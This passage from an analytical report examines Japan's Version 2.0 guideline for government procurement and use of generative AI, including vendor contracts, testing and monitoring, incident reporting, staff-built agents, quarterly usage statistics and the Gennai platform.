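After a failure, the vendor should limit the damage, find the cause and correct the problem, stopping the service if necessary. It should also accept an audit where needed and, within reason, give the government the data needed to investigate. The first edition says this may include training data and algorithms.

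That last duty could be difficult to enforce. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model may have no access to the model's training data, and the developer may refuse to share it. The planner needs to check this before signing, because a vendor cannot hand over data it does not have, even if the contract requires it.

Version 2.0 deals with part of this problem by requiring planners to obtain information about the system they are buying, including its model, architecture and main performance indicators. For training data and methods, planners only have to make an effort to find out what is reasonably needed to assess the risks. The secretariat based this addition on the AI Safety Institute's guidance on responding to AI incidents.

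Version 2.0 also gives more realistic advice on quality. The first edition's item on completion focused on when the vendor had to finish and how the ministry would accept the work. Version 2.0 recognises that a vendor may be unable to guarantee a given level of accuracy, because accuracy depends partly on the underlying model and its training data. The contract can instead require technical support to improve quality.

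The planner should still specify everything the vendor can deliver, such as the user interface, the filters and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). For the system prompt, the contract could set the structure, required content and maximum length without guaranteeing a level of performance. For RAG systems, the contract should also state whether the ministry receives the programs that prepare documents for searching or only uses them as a service. Without those programs, the ministry might own its database but struggle to update it with another vendor.

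### Avoiding dependence on one vendor

Both editions warn that relying on one vendor can raise costs, and that relying on one family of models can also entrench its biases. The first edition's only basic requirement under this heading was to disclose the model and version. Its bonus items covered access to hidden prompts and settings, export of chat histories and prompt templates, and a choice of several models.

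Version 2.0 makes ease of changing vendors or systems a basic requirement, which the vendor must be able to take into account when designing and operating the system. Suggested measures include standard interfaces and a software layer between the model and the rest of the system, so that developers can replace the model without rebuilding the whole system.

Offering a choice of several models remains a bonus item, so a ministry can buy a system with only one model, provided the design allows for a later move to another. This seems a reasonable compromise, since running several models costs money and a small project may never need them. But such a design gives less assurance than a tested switch, and the sheet does not require the vendor to demonstrate one before the ministry accepts the system. The ministry would also still have to adjust its prompts and repeat its tests with the new model.

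### The preference for start-ups

The Guideline also uses government purchasing to support Japan's AI start-ups. When planners assess bids, they must give credit to digital start-ups under rules the government adopted in January 2024. The Guideline leaves the amount of credit to those rules.

Planners should also consider the Digital Marketplace, a Digital Agency website where ministries can find online software and companies that help install it. The agency expects this to speed up purchases and give smaller companies easier access to government work.

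The first edition also described SBIR, a research support scheme for small businesses. Companies that receive certain subsidies under it can enter almost any government tender, regardless of their bidding grade or previous sales. Version 2.0 leaves out this description but keeps the credit for start-ups and the advice to use the marketplace.

The preference for start-ups may conflict with the check sheets. A large company can spread the cost of preparing governance documents and test results over many bids, while a start-up may have to prepare them all for its first bid. Planners can reduce this burden by asking only for evidence that matters to the project.

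Buying from a start-up may also do little to reduce dependence on large model developers. If the start-up's product runs on a foreign company's model, the ministry still depends on that company's prices and updates.

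## Running a system, handling failures and the record since 2025

Once the ministry has chosen a vendor, the planner tests the system and writes rules for its users. After release, responsibility passes to the provider, the official who runs the system.

### Tests and rules before release

The planner draws up scenarios based on the system's purpose, then checks that the system runs reliably and that its output is good enough. The Guideline suggests looking for biased output, output that is taboo in the relevant field, and failures to meet the specification. It also suggests combining independent internal and external tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

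Planners who cannot write the scenarios alone can interview future users or consult the developers. If the system is for the public, members of the public may take part in the tests. For the benefits chatbot described earlier, one useful scenario would involve a person who qualifies only under an exception to the main rule, because a fluent answer could easily leave out the exception.

The Guideline sets no pass mark, and nobody outside the project has to confirm the results. The planner decides when the system is ready.

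The planner's rules for the system cover its purpose, the data users may enter, prohibited uses and whom to contact in an emergency. Users should also know its technical limits, such as the maximum prompt length, and that the ministry may collect their prompts and the answers. Version 2.0 added that a system for the general public should preferably have terms of use that each person agrees to. The Digital Agency prepared notes on drafting such terms but kept them for government use.

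### Monitoring after release

The provider's main tools are samples of the system's logs and surveys of its users.

| Problem | Suggested checks |
|---|---|
| Poor or biased output | Sample prompts and answers, examine the grounds for the answers, survey users |
| Use for other purposes | Look for prompts unrelated to the work, ask users why they use the system |
| Leaks and misuse of personal data | Look for confidential information the system should not receive and for personal data used beyond its purpose |
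| New kinds of attack | Read reports of incidents and of weaknesses in the model |

These are examples, and the Guideline does not set the sample size or how often to sample. Sampling finds common faults much more easily than rare ones. If one answer in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a random sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing none of them. The reviewer also has to recognise the error. So for a system used in important work, the provider would need complaints and targeted tests as well as samples.

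Version 2.0 added a requirement that the official acting as provider check major model updates before users get them. The official must confirm that output is still good enough and free of inappropriate bias, and look at changes in security, performance and cost. The same check applies after large-scale additional training. The first edition only suggested, in the procurement check sheet, that vendors test new models. Requiring an official to do this is an improvement, but it depends on the vendor announcing the update early enough.

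Version 2.0 also covers harm to outsiders. A provider who learns that the system is infringing someone's rights may have to take reasonable steps to correct this. The Digital Agency warns that failing to act after that point could increase the ministry's risk of liability.

### What staff have to do

The Annex 2 template requires staff to check the AI output they use, and they are responsible for the decisions they base on it. They should be able to explain the material and should reword it if necessary. They also have to consider whether the information behind an answer makes it confidential. For example, a summary of an unpublished policy draft may need the same protection as the draft. Staff should also check transcripts for errors in names.

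Under the public records law of 2009, a document that staff write with AI is an administrative document if the ministry keeps it for organisational use. The template cites a Cabinet Office notice of February 2025, which gives draft minutes of an advisory council as an example and stresses the need to check their accuracy. Prompts and answers can also become administrative documents if staff share them within the organisation.

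An official could develop an argument in a private chat with an AI system and copy only the result into a memo. The memo becomes a record, but the chat may not, even if the system's log contains it. Someone who later examines the decision might not learn how much of the reasoning came from AI.

### Agents that staff build

Under Version 2.0, ministries must either restrict staff-built agents that act on unchecked output or have staff report them before use. Suppose an official builds an agent that reads incoming questions and drafts replies. If the system's rules allow staff to build agents that send replies themselves, the official must report such an agent before using it, but doesn't have to report one whose replies the official always reads before sending.

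The rule requires a report but not approval, and it does not specify what the CAIO should do next. An agent whose output is unchecked is rated high-risk on the assessment sheet, so the CAIO may have to report it to the Advisory Board. Reporting agents this way would work for a few but hardly for thousands.

The rule matters most for Gennai, the Digital Agency's shared platform. In September 2026 the agency planned to let staff build agents there from about October, using either Agent Chat, which would work through an ordinary chat window, or Gennai Kobo ("workshop"). Agents in Gennai Kobo would be able to edit files, run commands and fetch web pages in chains of tens to hundreds of steps. An official who reads only the final document may not have judged the earlier results it relies on, and the Guideline does not define how thorough the check must be.

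Staff would also be able to use an online marketplace to share "skills" with other ministries. Skills are work procedures written so that an agent can carry them out. The reporting rule applies when someone creates an agent, so it is unclear whether a colleague who downloads a skill and runs it without checks must report it again, even if their work is riskier.

*Japan to Introduce Autonomous AI in 500 Central Government Tasks This Year* (Seo, 2026) cited a Nikkei report that the government would use autonomous AI in Gennai for more than 500 tasks by the end of 2026, including drafting budget requests and handling applications. The agency's design principles for Gennai call for people to stay involved and not simply accept results, but they don't specify which steps someone must check.

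### When something goes wrong

The Guideline assumes that some failures will happen despite all precautions, so each CAIO prepares a procedure for risk cases in advance. Version 2.0 added three examples:

- a voice system sounds like a famous person, who asks the ministry to stop using it
- a ministry publishes an unnatural-looking AI image without noticing the problem, and the public criticises it
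- inaccurate speech recognition changes the meaning of an important record

The last example could proceed as follows:

1. **Detection.** Someone points out that the minutes of a meeting misstate what a participant said. The official who used the tool reports this promptly to the CAIO if it is particularly serious.
2. **Response.** The CAIO and the provider lead the response, which depends on the severity. They might correct the minutes, check other transcripts and suspend the tool.
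3. **First report.** The CAIO informs the Advisory Board's secretariat when the case occurs.
4. **Second report.** The CAIO reports again after the response. The secretariat collects the lessons and advises ministries where necessary.

The procedure sets no deadline for either report and does not require the case to be published. The threshold for reporting is also high, because a risk case by definition has potentially serious effects, and the template limits reports to the particularly serious ones. A CAIO who copies this wording may not hear of lesser cases that would reveal a pattern.

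The Digital Agency's March 2026 slides grouped possible failures by the stage at which they occur. They placed discriminatory output at the stage when the model generates its answer, and harm from false information at a later stage, when someone checks the answer and decides to use it. Protection against false information therefore depends on careful staff as much as on a better model.

Some failures are also security incidents. The Guideline gives the example of an attacker corrupting training data, which makes a model less accurate and more likely to give biased answers. In such cases, the security and AI teams work together, normally under the ministry's procedure for security incidents. They may also use the contract to obtain data from the vendor or carry out an audit.

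If personal data leaks, the ministry follows its existing procedure for leaks, and its privacy officials coordinate with those handling the risk case. The March slides listed entering confidential information into an external service as a possible risk case. The list in Version 2.0 does not include it, so a ministry could treat such a leak purely as a security or privacy matter, and the Board might never hear of it.

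### The quarterly reports

All 25 ministries had begun using generative AI by the September 2025 report, according to the OECD's *Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database. The Digital Agency's *2025年度第2回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026) and the summary that followed it in March 2026 give more detail.

| | End of September 2025 | End of December 2025 |
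|---|---|---|
| Projects reported | 306 | 319 |
| Projects in use | 275 | 282 |
| Ministries with ministry-wide use | 17 | 18 |
| Projects for government staff | 295 | 306 |
| Of these, projects with class 2 or personal data | 58 | 81 |
| Projects for people outside government | 10 | 10 |
| Risk cases | 0 | 0 |

The number of projects is a poor measure of how much staff use AI, because a chatbot for one office and a platform for a whole ministry each count as one. In December, 205 of the 306 staff projects served a single division or smaller unit. Most projects were general-purpose tools that staff used by typing prompts or loading files. Only 32 of the 282 in use searched a ministry's own data or used a model trained on it.

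The share of staff projects that handled class 2 or personal information changed fastest, rising from 20% to 26% in three months. This fits what the secretariat expected when it removed the data question from the risk test, and it makes access controls and log checks more important.

Ministries had also discontinued 42 projects, most of them general-purpose tools. The summary gives no reasons, so these could be failures, finished trials or tools that staff replaced with better ones.

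The Digital Agency withheld the pages on high-risk projects from both summaries, so the number of these projects is not public. The secretariat has said only that there were few.

The absence of risk cases is the only one of these figures that relates to harm, and it is weak evidence that the rules work. Most projects handled no sensitive information, and only four were for the general public. The threshold for a risk case is high, and a CAIO can count only what staff notice and report. There is also no comparable figure from before the Guideline. For the September report, the agency simplified the form and asked only for the number of risk cases. CAIOs must still report each case separately, but incidents they judge not serious enough to qualify do not appear in the quarterly figures.

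The published summaries don't report purchasing results such as prices, the number of bidders or vendor performance. They do give examples of project targets. One project aimed to cut drafting time, review time and the number of rejected drafts by 30% each, and another aimed to halve search time.

The reports cover a period before the first edition applied in full, so they are not evidence of how well Version 2.0 works. The Board also receives them late. It discussed the September figures on 13 January and the December figures on 10 March. A newer report was on the agenda for 14 July 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *The 5th Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026).

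### Gennai

The largest case is Gennai, which the Digital Agency built and began using internally in May 2025, then opened to staff in 19 ministries and agencies from January 2026. The agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI” Targeting 180,000 Employees* (2026) announced access for about 100,000 staff from 29 May, rising in stages to about 180,000. The defence, education, health and economy ministries were among those due to join from June. By September, the agency described the pilot as covering 180,000 staff in all ministries.

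These numbers cover people with access, not regular users. In the Digital Agency's own trial, 717 staff ran the most popular app at least once between May and July 2025, and demand was highest for chat and writing (Digital Agency, 2025).

By September 2026 Gennai had more than 40 apps. Besides chat and translation, staff can use them to research laws, sort public comments and check official documents against the government's style rules. One app suggests what information a ministry may withhold under the disclosure law. An error there could deny someone information they are entitled to, so the official's own judgement matters more than it does in a translation.

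In the spring of 2026, staff could choose between Amazon's Nova Lite and several of Anthropic's Claude models. In May, the agency signed contracts with the Japanese suppliers NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. Some ministries are to test how well these suppliers' models suit government work. The agency planned to invite bids in November for Japanese models to use from fiscal 2027.

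Several features of Gennai match the Guideline closely. Contracts forbid model suppliers from training on officials' inputs and outputs, processing stays in Japan, and the loosely connected design is meant to make parts replaceable. The system can handle class 2 information, though each ministry sets its own limits. Gennai shows that a large project can meet important parts of the Guideline, but it is unclear whether the Guideline led to these choices, because the same agency drafted it and designed Gennai.

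There is little evidence of benefits. The agency's dashboard tracks use, and its design principles also call for monitoring costs, faults and risks. The agency has published no measured savings from the wider pilot. According to Apolitical, a platform for public servants, the agency itself thinks limited use of chat tools alone has brought little fundamental improvement.

Better evidence may come from the pilot, which is part of a programme with a budget of 4.4 billion yen. KDDI, a telecommunications company, supports users and collects their views to help the government decide whether to make Gennai a permanent shared service. Gartner Japan, a consultancy, is studying how staff use it. Both contracts run until March 2027. Ministries are due to pay for Gennai themselves from April, so they may have to commit money before the final results are out.

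The most visible use is drafting ministers' answers for the Diet. Gennai has offered a set of apps for this since March 2026. The South Korean news site Digital Today reported in May that the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, had told the upper house that the answer he was giving was drafted with Gennai. Staff had then checked the facts, and Matsumoto had given final approval. The staff template requires this kind of human check.

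Mizuho Umemura, a lawmaker from the Sanseito party, had asked how much AI contributed and warned against formulaic answers. Matsumoto said the share was hard to quantify. He argued that faster drafting would give staff more time to check the content, but gave no figures for time saved or errors.

NTT Docomo Business is developing a more specialised tool for Diet answers under a contract that runs until March 2027. The tool is meant to analyse a question, find supporting material, write a draft and look for contradictions. Under the risk test, work that demands a high degree of explanation can count as having grave effects. If Diet answers count as such work, the tool is likely to be high-risk even if staff check its drafts carefully. The agency has not published its list of high-risk projects, so outsiders cannot tell whether it classed the tool as high-risk.
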